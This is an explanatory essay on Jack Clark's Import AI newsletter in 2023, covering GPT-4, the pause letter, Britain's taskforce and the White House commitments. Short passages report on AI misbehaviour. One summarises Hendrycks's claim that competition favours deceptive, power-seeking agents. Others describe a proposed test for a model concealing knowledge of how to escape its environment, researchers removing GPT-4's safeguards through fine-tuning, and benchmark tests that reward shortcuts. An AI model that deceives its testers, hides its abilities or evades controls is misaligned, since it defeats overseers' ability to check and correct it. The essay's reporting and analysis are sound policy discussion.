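# Import AI in 2023: Jack Clark's newsletter on GPT-4, frontier AI policy and the Bletchley summit

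## What was Import AI in 2023, and how did Clark write about his own company?

Jack Clark writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. He is also a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and he led its policy work in 2023. He comes from Brighton, England, and has a background in the humanities, according to his host in the podcast interview *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He began as a technology reporter, covering distributed systems for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg, and likes to say that he was the world's only reporter on each beat. He then became policy director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later left to help found Anthropic.

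He also had public roles. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was a fellow, lists him as a member of the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI. The biography on Import AI's website also lists the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, where he served from 2021 to 2024. So in 2023 he was reporting on the AI industry while helping to run one of its leading companies and advising officials about it.

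Clark says the newsletter exists to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people. His reason is political. He thinks the people who build AI know far more about it than everyone else, and that closing this gap will help keep society stable while the technology changes it.

Import AI's readership in 2023 is uncertain, but figures from other years put it somewhere between 25,000 and 70,000. A biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published for a hearing listed more than ten thousand readers, and by 2022 the OECD's speaker page, *Jack Clark*, listed more than 25,000. The figure of 70,000 on the newsletter's own site dates from 2024 or later. By 2026, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from the United Nations agency ITU, listed more than 100,000. All of these numbers come from biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves.

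### How an issue is put together

An issue usually has four to seven items and a story. Each item opens with a headline and a jokey line beneath it, then summarises a paper, product or policy document, quoting heavily. A comment headed "Why this matters" follows, which contains most of Clark's opinions, and the item ends with a link.

The Alpaca item in *Import AI 321*, from March 2023, is typical. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by further training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on answers they collected from a much larger OpenAI model. The whole job cost about $600. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. Clark reported this and added that Alpaca had passed his own test, which was to ask it how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. He also wrote that OpenAI's terms forbid people to train commercial competitors on its outputs, but that criminals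 don't care about terms of service.

The short science-fiction story at the end appears under the title "Tech Tales", followed by a list of its inspirations. The story in issue 321 consists of the instructions that a few grieving relatives typed into a machine to get a speech for their father's funeral. Clark uses some of the stories to make arguments that he could not easily make in a news item. In *Import AI 323*, Clark (2023) told of engineers who sense that their AI systems are becoming strange but are ignored because they cannot tie the strangeness to any direct harm. He compared them with the risk departments of banks before the 2008 crash. Although Clark is a company co-founder himself, he had his narrator cite Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

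These are the main events that the newsletter had to keep up with in 2023:

- Early March: the weights of LLaMA, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model, leak onto file-sharing networks.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
- 24 April: the British government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks.
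- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
- 11 July: Anthropic releases Claude 2.
- 21 July: seven companies, Anthropic among them, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 17 November: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
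- 21 November: Anthropic releases Claude 2.1.

### The releases of Claude

Clark explained in issue 321 that he "rarely" wrote about OpenAI releases, partly because he used to work there and partly because the releases got so much publicity that he had little to add. He then made an exception for GPT-4, which interested him more as a piece of political power than as technology.

He seems to have followed a stricter rule for Anthropic, without announcing it. Issue 321, published the week both companies released their models, has an item on GPT-4 and nothing on Claude. Issue 323, of 3 April, has no item on Claude either. Claude 2 has no item in *Import AI 334* (Clark, 2023), published on the eve of its release, or in *Import AI 336* (Clark, 2023), from mid-August. The first covers a British taskforce, a method for shrinking models and $2.8 billion of AI deals, and the second covers chip-backed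 debt, an opinion poll and a million pictures of insects. The evidence is fullest for Claude 2.1. Issues 346 to 353 run without a break from the end of October into December, and none of the eight has an item on it.

Those eight issues mention Anthropic only in passing. In *Import AI 353*, Clark noted that Meta had trained a moderation model partly on an Anthropic dataset of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Elsewhere, Claude appears in lists beside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, and Anthropic in lists of leading American laboratories. The issues also have no item on Altman's dismissal, probably the most talked-about event in the industry that autumn, so a general lack of interest in corporate news may explain some of how little Clark wrote about Anthropic. It can't explain all of it, since he regularly covered other companies' fundraising and models.

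There is a decent case for saying nothing, since praising Claude would have been advertising and criticising it would have put Clark in an awkward position with his colleagues. Readers could also get the news elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reported that the model scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, up from 73.0% for Claude 1.3, and above the 90th percentile on the reading and writing parts of the GRE, the American test for graduate school applicants.

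But Clark's silence about Anthropic also spared it the treatment that its competitors got. When the start-up Inflection said it was building the largest AI cluster in the world, Clark called the claim "likely wrong" and asked whether its rivals were expected to spend their money on daiquiris and jet skis. In issue 348 he remarked "That's bad!" about the published scores of Aleph Alpha, a German company, because newer models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA 2 scored far higher. Both judgements look fair, but neither item mentions that Clark co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. The GPT-4 item discloses that he once worked at OpenAI, but not that he now worked for a company that had released a rival model the same week. The newsletter was meant to close the gap between insiders and everyone else, and Claude was the model Clark could have told readers the most about.

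Clark was open about his job. The newsletter's description names it, and The Decoder identified him as an Anthropic co-founder when it quoted his comment on chip-backed debt. He was most careful when he wrote about policy or himself. In *Import AI 320*, he discussed forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and listed Anthropic first among the places where he had a stake in the subject. He mentioned his years at Bloomberg when he covered Bloomberg's language model. In issue 334, he told readers that he also wrote private memos for his company and for people in policy, a useful disclosure because his public writing covers the same subjects. His essay on the British taskforce, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), warned twice that his views might differ from Anthropic's and named Anthropic among the companies whose claims a government should check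 for itself.

His comments did not always suit his employer either. In November researchers showed that they could remove GPT-4's safeguards for under $245 using OpenAI's own customisation service. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to their models through APIs, which let customers use a model while the company keeps the weights. Clark asked in issue 349 whether APIs might be the wrong approach for very powerful systems.

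### The SWE-bench item

In October 2023 Clark did write about Claude at some length, because other people had tested it. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had built SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem starts from an "issue", a user's report of a bug or missing feature on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to particular lines. The researchers apply the patch and count the problem as solved if the project's own tests pass.

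A whole project is too long for a model to read at once, so something has to pick the files it sees. The researchers tried this in two ways. One was ordinary retrieval, a keyword search over the code. The other they called an "oracle": they gave the model exactly the files that the human programmer had edited in the real fix. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 344*, reported these scores:

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Given the right files |
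|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.20% | 0.52% |

Anthropic's model came first, but its 1.96% was only about 45 of the 2,294 problems. Clark added two caveats in GPT-4's favour. Claude 2 could take in about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, three times as many as GPT-4, which helps when the input is many source files. The researchers had also run GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the problems, so its true score might be higher or lower.

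The point about the sample is more generous to GPT-4 than it needed to be. A quarter of the benchmark is about 574 problems, and GPT-4 solved ten of them, or 1.74%. Chance could plausibly move a result like that to anywhere between 1% and 3%, which still leaves GPT-4 behind. The point about length qualifies the win but also helps Anthropic, since a large input window was one of its selling points. The item reports the numbers fairly, but it leaves out a disclosure Clark could easily have made, that he works for the company that made the winning model.

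Clark wrote in the item's headline that fully automated software engineers were "going to take a while", and he twice called the test "reassuringly hard". In his closing comment, he wrote that at a much higher score, "perhaps 90%", he could imagine fully automating some chunk of software work, with language models as virtual employees that review code and answer requests on their own.

It took two and a half years to get close. According to *SWE-bench* on Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark records, the best score was 12.5% in March 2024, 27% that August and 87.6% in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 set the record. Anthropic's reported results are consistent with those scores, rising from 22% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.42% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

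The recent scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that human programmers had checked and found solvable, rather than from the test Clark described. The testing method has also changed. In 2023 a model received some files and wrote a patch. Later models work as agents, inside software that lets them open files, run code and try again, and Anthropic has pointed out that this software can change a score significantly even when the model stays the same. Easier conditions and better tools therefore account for some of the rise from 1.96% to 87.6%, though surely not most of it.

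A worse problem with the number is that the benchmark's problems and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Codesota reports that OpenAI stopped using Verified for this reason, and because some of its tests rewarded shortcuts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both passed 70% on Verified but solved about 23% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder version with problems that its makers kept out of public view. Those models are from 2025, so the gap doesn't show what current ones can do. But it does suggest that 90% on Verified is a much weaker result than the 90% Clark had in mind.

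Clark's 90% figure was therefore a poor threshold. A SWE-bench score could not have settled the matter anyway, because the test checks whether a patch works and doesn't cover reviewing code or deciding what to build. His description of the work has proved more accurate. Agents that take an issue, write the patch and run the tests on their own became ordinary tools while scores were still well below 90%. The introduction to his Conversations with Tyler interview mentions his "repeatedly underestimating AI progress", and this item, which took reassurance from the test's difficulty, is a small example.

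## What did Clark make of GPT-4 and the calls to pause?

OpenAI published so little about how it had made GPT-4 that Clark could not answer the main technical questions in issue 321, on 21 March 2023. The model was bigger than its predecessors and had learned from more data, but he wrote "We don't know" about both the amount of data and the amount of compute. He thought OpenAI was withholding the figures for competitive and safety reasons.

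The published results showed GPT-4 doing much better on benchmarks known to be hard. It could take in images, such as a photo of scrappy handwritten notes, and follow the instructions in them, and it could handle more than 25,000 tokens at once. Clark put the gains down to scale and called them more of "the bitter lesson", the researcher Richard Sutton's phrase for the way general methods with more computing power tend to beat clever ones built on human knowledge. That was a reasonable guess, but OpenAI kept the size of the training run secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods.

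Clark also argued that GPT-4 had a capability overhang, or abilities that neither its makers nor its users had yet found. After OpenAI trained the model, people learned what it could do by trying things, because nobody programs a language model's abilities one by one. Image input and longer documents gave them more to try. He wrote that the uses people saw in March were "the comparatively dumb ones", and that smarter ones would turn up over the following months and years. New misuses would turn up too, since a company can only test for the dangers it thinks of. The programmer Simon Willison picked out this passage for his blog the next day.

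Clark was most interested in the politics of GPT-4, which he called "hard power politics rendered via computation". It could do many kinds of knowledge work, but one private company held the weights, and everyone else had to use it through an API on that company's terms. He thought ChatGPT had already permanently changed education and that GPT-4 would affect economic life too. He therefore thought people should compare GPT-4 to a large oil refinery at the start of the oil age rather than to ordinary subscription software. The refineries eventually provoked a political reaction, and he gave antitrust law and the formation of the intelligence services as examples. He expected similar "political snapbacks" once the world understood what GPT-4 was.

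Clark was blunter in the same issue's item on James Phillips, a former British government adviser. He wrote that when forces outside government acquire hard power, the result is either a messy revolution or a wild overreaction by the state, and that he couldn't see why Western governments were taking that risk.

### How far the refinery comparison goes

A company that controls a model's weights, as Anthropic does with Claude, has real power because it can set the price, refuse customers, and change or withdraw a model that other businesses depend on. Outsiders can examine the model only by sending it requests. Clark added that models carry political ideologies, which gives their owners some influence over what users read. In *Import AI 326*, Clark (2023) took China's draft rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" as a sign that Beijing also saw AI companies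 as political forces.

The owner's power depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. Standard Oil, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911, had controlled most American refining. GPT-4 had a competitor on the day it came out, and Google followed with PaLM 2 in May. By August the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was using Claude 2 by default and adding GPT-4 when he cared about the quality of the answer (*AI #26*, 2023).

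Unlike with a refinery, someone can come close to copying a language model by using its output. In the same issue that made the refinery comparison, Clark reported that the Stanford team had used the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters (learned numbers) to bring one with 7 billion close to it on some tasks. Training was also getting cheaper. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, reported that the start-up Mosaic had trained a decent version of the image generator Stable Diffusion for under $50,000, when the original had cost around $300,000 in mid-2022.

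Two weeks later, in *Import AI 330*, Clark (2023) described BLOOMChat, which SambaNova had built on an open model. In SambaNova's own study across six languages, people preferred BLOOMChat's answers 45.25% of the time and GPT-4's 54.75%. "The world as a collective is busy willing open source variants into existence," Clark wrote. He had already called the choice between centralised and decentralised AI the biggest AI policy debate of the 2020s.

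A company's own preference study is weak evidence that an open model had nearly caught up, though, and Mowshowitz thought in August that Llama 2, Meta's newest open-weight model, was "not very good". The strongest models of 2023 stayed with a few companies that could afford the data centres. More competition didn't make those companies more open. Google disclosed about as little about PaLM 2 as OpenAI had about GPT-4, which Clark called "mutually assured reduction in knowledge". Each company that withholds information gives its rivals a reason to do the same. So Clark's argument mostly holds if "a single private sector actor" is changed to a handful of them, and he had written of a small set of companies in the Phillips item.

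Clark's prediction of a backlash is harder to credit because it was so vague. He gave no date or country, and his two examples have little in common. Antitrust law was a response to the oil companies, but he didn't explain how refineries led to intelligence services.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Researchers and campaigners organised a response almost at once. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, the day after issue 321, but was published about a week later. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts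 would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also asked policymakers for a longer list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, watermarks for synthetic content, and liability for harm.

By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not Clark or anyone else from Anthropic.

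The institute answered the main objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Critics had said that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, so the institute proposed using training compute as a stand-in for power. This is workable, although OpenAI hadn't disclosed the figure for GPT-4. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also denied that concern about future systems meant ignoring discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. It cited the precedent of biologists who halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975. It admitted that its own governance proposals would take much longer than six months, and that some early signatures had been fake.

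Other critics objected to the letter for opposite reasons. Mowshowitz's *AI #5* (2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had said in Time that the letter didn't go far enough, while the economist Tyler Cowen wanted to go ahead with more advanced AI, partly because of China.

Clark's refinery comparison in issue 321 makes a pause look feasible, since a government can find and count refineries. The institute likewise said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models. But the overhang Clark described in the same issue makes a pause look less useful. The institute wasn't asking anyone to withdraw existing systems, so people would have kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 throughout the six months.

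On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a much less demanding statement. Its signatories agreed, in one sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it committed them to no specific action. Critics called it a distraction from harms AI was already causing, and asked why people who feared extinction were still building the technology.

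### What Clark wrote that spring

Clark has no item on the pause letter in *Import AI 322* (2023), which is dated 27 March and probably went out before the letter became public. He doesn't mention it in issue 323 (3 April) or issue 326 (24 April) either. But he did write about the fears behind it.

In issue 323, Clark gave a sympathetic account of a paper by Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argued that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents work best against their rivals, and that this competition selects for agents that deceive and seek power. He also argued that as AI systems come to design their successors, people lose influence over the successors' goals. Clark insisted that Hendrycks was "not a crank" and listed his technical work. He didn't mention that Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, which would publish the extinction statement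 two months later.

Clark asked why Hendrycks would write a long paper that people were bound to mock, and concluded that the simplest explanation was fear. That is a good reason to believe Hendrycks was sincere but little evidence that he was right, and Clark didn't test the evolutionary argument. Clark also wrote that more researchers were voicing alarm every week, but didn't mention the thousands who had just signed a letter.

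In the closing story of issue 326, Clark imagined a world with the sort of compute controls the letter's signatories wanted. Its narrator runs an "Unregistered Computer" built from hardware that predates the "Tracking Accords". The operators make money from banned models and weapons systems, and they print "Don't Tread On Me" on T-shirts with a picture of a chip. Over the years, criminals replace hobbyists among their customers. The jobs come to include disinformation and chemistry questions that may concern poison or explosives, and the criminals who protect the machine also watch its operators. What the computer does is frightening, so the story isn't an argument for leaving compute alone, but the controls in it have pushed the most dangerous work to the people least fit to do it.

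In these issues, Clark commented directly on a pause only once, in an item in issue 330 on Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had announced a platform that would let a commander ask which special forces units were closest to enemy tanks and had enough missiles to attack. Clark wrote that amid all the talk of slowdowns, "when things are existential to states, states are unlikely to slow down". This is a serious objection to a long halt, but a weaker one to a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, since Palantir was building its product on existing models. States have also accepted limits on weapons before, notably in the 1972 ban on biological weapons, although some violated it.

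In the same issue, Clark discussed a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which received answers from 51 of the 92 experts it contacted. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks and test for dangerous abilities before release. Agreement was lowest on measures that involve other laboratories, such as notifying them before a release, and on avoiding sudden jumps in capability. Clark observed that companies could adopt the popular measures alone, but the unpopular ones would either break antitrust law or need hard regulation. A joint pause would plainly face the same obstacle, and he thought that regulating the field would probably take several governments.

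### The essay on confusion

Clark set out his own view most fully on 21 August, in an essay that opens *Import AI 337* (2023). He wrote that people were looking at the same facts and reaching radically different conclusions, and that he was confused. Most of the questions he asked concern proposals like those in the pause letter and the extinction statement, though he named neither. Mowshowitz went through the questions within days and found very few of them confusing.

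Clark saw that one view of safety favours having a few large developers build AI, because fewer developers are easier to watch, while a fear of concentrated power favours having many. Mowshowitz said that frontier models should be centralised, to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, and that everyday applications should not be. That division is sensible, but it doesn't address Clark's worry in March about who would control the frontier.

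Clark discussed whether safety can excuse authoritarian policy. He had noticed that the more certain people are of imminent doom, the more comfortable they become with harsh controls on who may develop AI, or even with bombing data centres. (Yudkowsky had written in Time that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.) Clark granted that this makes sense if you accept their premises. He also thought the safety problem was real. He had often seen AI systems behave in confusing ways that were hard to debug, and he called the methods for aligning and understanding them "juvenile" relative to what the systems could do. Yet he kept telling himself that there must be ways to make AI safer without shutting so many people out of it.

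Mowshowitz answered, "I really, really do not think that there are." Medicines are far less dangerous than the AI he had in mind, and nobody makes them safe without restricting access. Since he saw a substantial chance of human extinction, he thought giving up some access was well worth it, and said he would jump for joy if that was all it took. He noted that Clark had committed only to the "much weaker" claim that safety is a real issue. This was their main disagreement. How much access is worth giving up depends on how likely disaster is and how much the restriction would reduce that likelihood, and Clark estimated neither. His preference for milder remedies is understandable, but hard to assess without those estimates.

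Clark also asked whether anyone can stop, slow or choreograph progress. Science owes a lot to "crazy rebels", he wrote, so perhaps the wish for an orderly frontier is more of a "political aesthetic desire" than a logical one. Mowshowitz replied that AI no longer advances that way, because it now needs large teams, accumulated skill and a lot of compute. Mowshowitz had the stronger argument, and Clark had already supplied some evidence for it. In issue 321 he had compared AI start-ups to capital-intensive factories, which are much easier to regulate than lone geniuses.

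Two technical developments could still undermine that answer. Developers might learn to train strong models on scattered computers, which would be harder to police than a single large cluster. Mowshowitz shared this worry but guessed that such efforts would stay far enough behind for a while. Someone might also invent a design five times more efficient than the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Mowshowitz was less worried about that because he thought it would bring events forward by only a year or so.

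Clark's last question was how much permission AI developers need from society before they change it irrevocably. Social media companies and Uber had asked for very little, and he wondered whether AI developers should do the same. He didn't answer, or mention that Anthropic was one of those developers. Mowshowitz thought developers must judge for themselves whether their work does good, while society decides what rules to impose. He wanted few rules for most technology, but he wanted regulation of anything that might kill everyone, probably including controls on compute.

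Clark ended by discussing his own role. He wrote that most frightening things begin with a small group deciding how the world "should" work, and that he was conscious of his "own agency here" and uneasy about it. But he thought that keeping quiet would also be a political act, like not voting. He wanted everyone with influence over AI to feel "fear, humility, self-doubt", and he also insisted that "something must be done", because powerful systems were spreading with few controls. He didn't say what should be done. That might be enough for a newsletter writer, but it is less satisfying from someone who was advising governments, because laboratories keep training larger models while their critics decide what to do.

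### The same doubts later

Clark kept most of these doubts. At the end of May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group around Yudkowsky, said it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In *Import AI 377*, Clark congratulated MIRI on its clarity but did not endorse its aim. He said he expressed his confusion publicly partly in reaction to people in AI policy who made overconfident claims about things they hadn't thought hard about. He exempted MIRI, whose members had spent decades on the subject, from this criticism and promised to write something "similarly blunt".

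In early June 2024, Willison quoted Clark on the danger of giving governments power over AI: "I guarantee we will not be able to take it back." Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI's effects on society and how fast its abilities were growing, as OpenAI had recommended when it released GPT-2 in 2019.

In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) opened an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" by explaining that many of the people who press for drastic measures literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world.

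Clark moved furthest toward the calls to pause in a later item on *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper about what it would take to stop AI development in an emergency. "We should definitely have the ability to choose to slowdown or stop," he wrote, though he did not call for a halt. But the paper recommends that international tracking of AI hardware begin soon, which would give governments the kind of power he had warned they would never give back.

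## What did Clark want governments to be able to do?

In issue 321, Clark wrote up a blog post by James Phillips, a former science and technology adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips said that in March 2023 the British public sector had fewer than 1,000 top-specification AI chips, shared by scientists in every field. He estimated that OpenAI was using at least 25 times as much computing capacity to train one model. He feared that Western governments were leaving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work a human can) to a few American companies. He wanted Britain to buy supercomputers comparable to those of the leading American laboratories and to build an elite public research laboratory. An advisory group with experience of frontier technology, rather than "legacy academic" expertise, would pick the projects.

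Clark called these ideas "pretty sensible" and thought any country could realistically adopt them. They fit his view that whoever controls the strongest models holds political power. But his own plan for Britain, written four months later, was much smaller. He wanted officials to be able to test other people's models but didn't think they needed the skills to train their own.

### The taskforce essay

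By then Britain had a body that might do the testing, the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, described it largely as an industrial project that would build "sovereign" capabilities, get public services to adopt AI and help the economy grow, with safety as one aim among several. The government's 18 June release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, emphasised safety research before the autumn summit.

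Clark published his advice to Hogarth's taskforce on 5 July. Because he wrote it while on paternity leave, he warned that it might not match Anthropic's views. He announced it in issue 334 as an experiment in being more specific than most policy writing.

Clark ranked the taskforce's possible jobs from P0 (it would achieve nothing useful without them) to P3 (nice to have). The only P0 job was making sure officials could put any question to any frontier model. They could then check companies' claims about their products, and whether a freely circulating model like LLaMA could be seriously misused. The government could also agree to a new model's release on condition that its own experts tested it first. Clark thought an API would be enough for about 90% of this work. Officials would need the weights mainly when no API existed, as with a leaked model they had to run themselves.

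Clark had good reason to put access first. The June press release reported that AI companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, but that wording let the companies decide how early and how much access to give. Clark's example of a conditional release would also have required a legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, and he didn't discuss where the taskforce would get that power.

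Clark put evaluations at P1, for both misuse and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend). On misuse, he wanted the taskforce to concentrate on dangers that a government can judge better than a company, for example by checking a model's answers against classified information. His example for misalignment was a test for deception, in which testers would ask a model about the closed environment it was running in and how someone could break out. A model that knew the answer but hid it would be showing a crude awareness of its own situation. Clark admitted that the example might be "dumb" and sounded like science fiction, but enough people were working on such problems that he thought governments should take the work seriously until someone proved it worthless. Another difficulty with the test is that a wrong answer looks the same whether the model is hiding something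 or just doesn't know.

Clark's main warning was about how bad the tests were. He said he had spoken hundreds of times with policymakers who assumed that good tests for fairness, biological risk or alignment already existed, and that he always told them reality was "worse than they think". He compared running evaluations to Sideshow Bob repeatedly stepping on rakes in The Simpsons, because the software was poor or undocumented, the tests were easy to misuse, and new ones were expensive. A government team that struggled with these problems in a disciplined way would at least teach other officials how little anyone could measure.

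He placed four more jobs at P2, each with a reason for not ranking it higher:

- **Tests of effects on society**, such as bias. Clark thought these were very important, but universities, companies and think tanks were already working on them and the taskforce had no special advantage.
- **A better science of evaluation.** This depended almost entirely on doing the P0 and P1 work first, and outside scientists might do it better using the taskforce's published results.
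- **A review of the field every six months.** Others already wrote such reviews, including the AI Index, which Clark co-chaired. He thought policy bodies spent too much time "producing paper", and that such a review could feel like policy work without changing anything.
- **Ideas for regulation.** People who can measure a property are better placed to regulate it. But proposing rules is a good way to make enemies inside government, so Clark thought the taskforce might need the prime minister's approval.

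Grants came last, at P3, because they make an institution feel influential and can waste a spectacular amount of money.

The most practical part of the essay is its staffing list for a team of 15 to 20 people. Clark wanted three engineers to build the software for querying models, two to run the computers and one to look after the tests. Five to ten researchers and subject experts would write new tests, and the team would also have two technical project managers, a communications professional and a charismatic full-time leader. He warned against using government supercomputers, which he considered slow and badly equipped, and preferred to rent from commercial cloud companies. This was quite a change from March, when he endorsed Phillips's national supercomputers, although a machine for querying models can be far smaller than one for training them.

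Clark gave no budget. Even at £200,000 each, twenty people would cost £4 million a year, so his plan could have run for many years on £100 million unless the computers were very expensive. He conceded he might have made the plan too technical. But he thought most government taskforces had the opposite problem, and that officials without technical staff either get "brainwashed" by industry or write papers too general to use.

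### Conjecture's objection

Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, published its own list on 21 July and linked to Clark's essay. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) gave evaluations a much smaller role. Testers mostly prompt a model in various ways and see what it does, so they can miss dangerous abilities that their prompts don't bring out. Conjecture therefore wanted the taskforce to state publicly that no existing test could certify a model as safe.

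Clark would have found this hard to dispute, since he had written in March that GPT-4 had abilities nobody had yet found. The two plans differ in what the government would do about such abilities. Conjecture wanted officials to test models during training and to end the training run if a model failed. Once a company has a finished model, it can use the model internally or have it stolen, even if the government forbids its release. LLaMA's weights leaked that March, so this was a realistic worry.

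Conjecture also proposed two limits on the compute used in training. Companies would face audits and close monitoring above the "Frontier Threshold", and training would be illegal by default above the higher "Horizon Threshold". Conjecture wanted to move research on the most powerful systems out of private companies and into a secure international facility. It also wanted a public website showing, among other things, each company's own estimate of the risk that its AI would cause human extinction.

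Conjecture was right that testing without a power to stop anything is weak. But most of the regulatory powers it proposed would have needed new law, and the government would have had to choose thresholds knowing very little about what models of a given size could do. The team Clark proposed could have started within weeks. The plans were compatible, since a government that wants to halt a dangerous training run needs people who can recognise one. But Clark wrote very little in his essay about what officials should do once they find something alarming.

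### The Security Council

On 18 July Clark briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI, which Britain had convened. According to the official record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), he said that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He said governments had to build their own capacity and make AI a shared project of the whole society.

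His first reason was that AI systems have useful abilities that are also dangerous, so one that helps biologists might help somebody make a biological weapon. His second was that nobody understands the systems well, which he compared to building engines without understanding combustion. He asked the diplomats to think of AI as labour, much like the work people do, except that companies can trade it as fast as computers run and it keeps getting cheaper and better. He said the companies that sell this labour will gain political influence. He included his own company, naming Claude alongside ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products of corporate interests.

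Clark again proposed testing as the remedy. He argued that AI should be rigorously evaluated, as emergency workers and soldiers are. There were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier models, which gave companies an information advantage over governments. He said any sensible regulation would begin with the ability to evaluate a system, while any failed regulation would begin with "grand policy ideas" that nobody could back up with measurements. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had spoken just before him and also complained of a "huge skills gap" in governments. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on agencies like the one for atomic energy, whereas Clark didn't propose any institution.

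Clark told the UN Security Council that companies could earn the world's trust if governments were able to test their products. A news report carried by The Independent put this a little more strongly, opening with the line that big technology companies can't be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems. Clark's remedy fell short of the goal, because testing lets a government find out what a company has made but doesn't give anyone else a share in deciding what to make.

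### The White House commitments

Three days later seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments.

The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means trying to make them misbehave. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computers or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies would also restrict access to unreleased weights, guard against insiders and offer rewards to outsiders who reported flaws. With each significant new model, they would publish a report on its abilities,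 limitations and safety tests, though they could leave out findings about dangerous abilities that were irresponsible to disclose. They also promised to share information about risks, label AI-generated audio and pictures, and research social harms.

The commitments about particular models applied only to ones "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which exempted GPT-4, Claude 2 and any later model that didn't surpass them. Clark's top priority was for the government to be able to test models itself, but the commitments gave it no right to do so and no way to punish a company that broke them. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until such rules were in place.

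Issue 334 went out before both the UN briefing and the commitments, and the main items of issue 336, in mid-August, covered other topics. Readers who wanted to know how Anthropic was keeping its promises had to look elsewhere, and for a long time they could find little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that voluntary commitments were still the main way of getting safety measures adopted, and that no binding American rules ensured that companies kept them.

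Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies (the original seven and nine that signed later) had kept them. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. The original seven averaged 69%, pulled down by Inflection's 37%, and all 16 averaged just over 50%.

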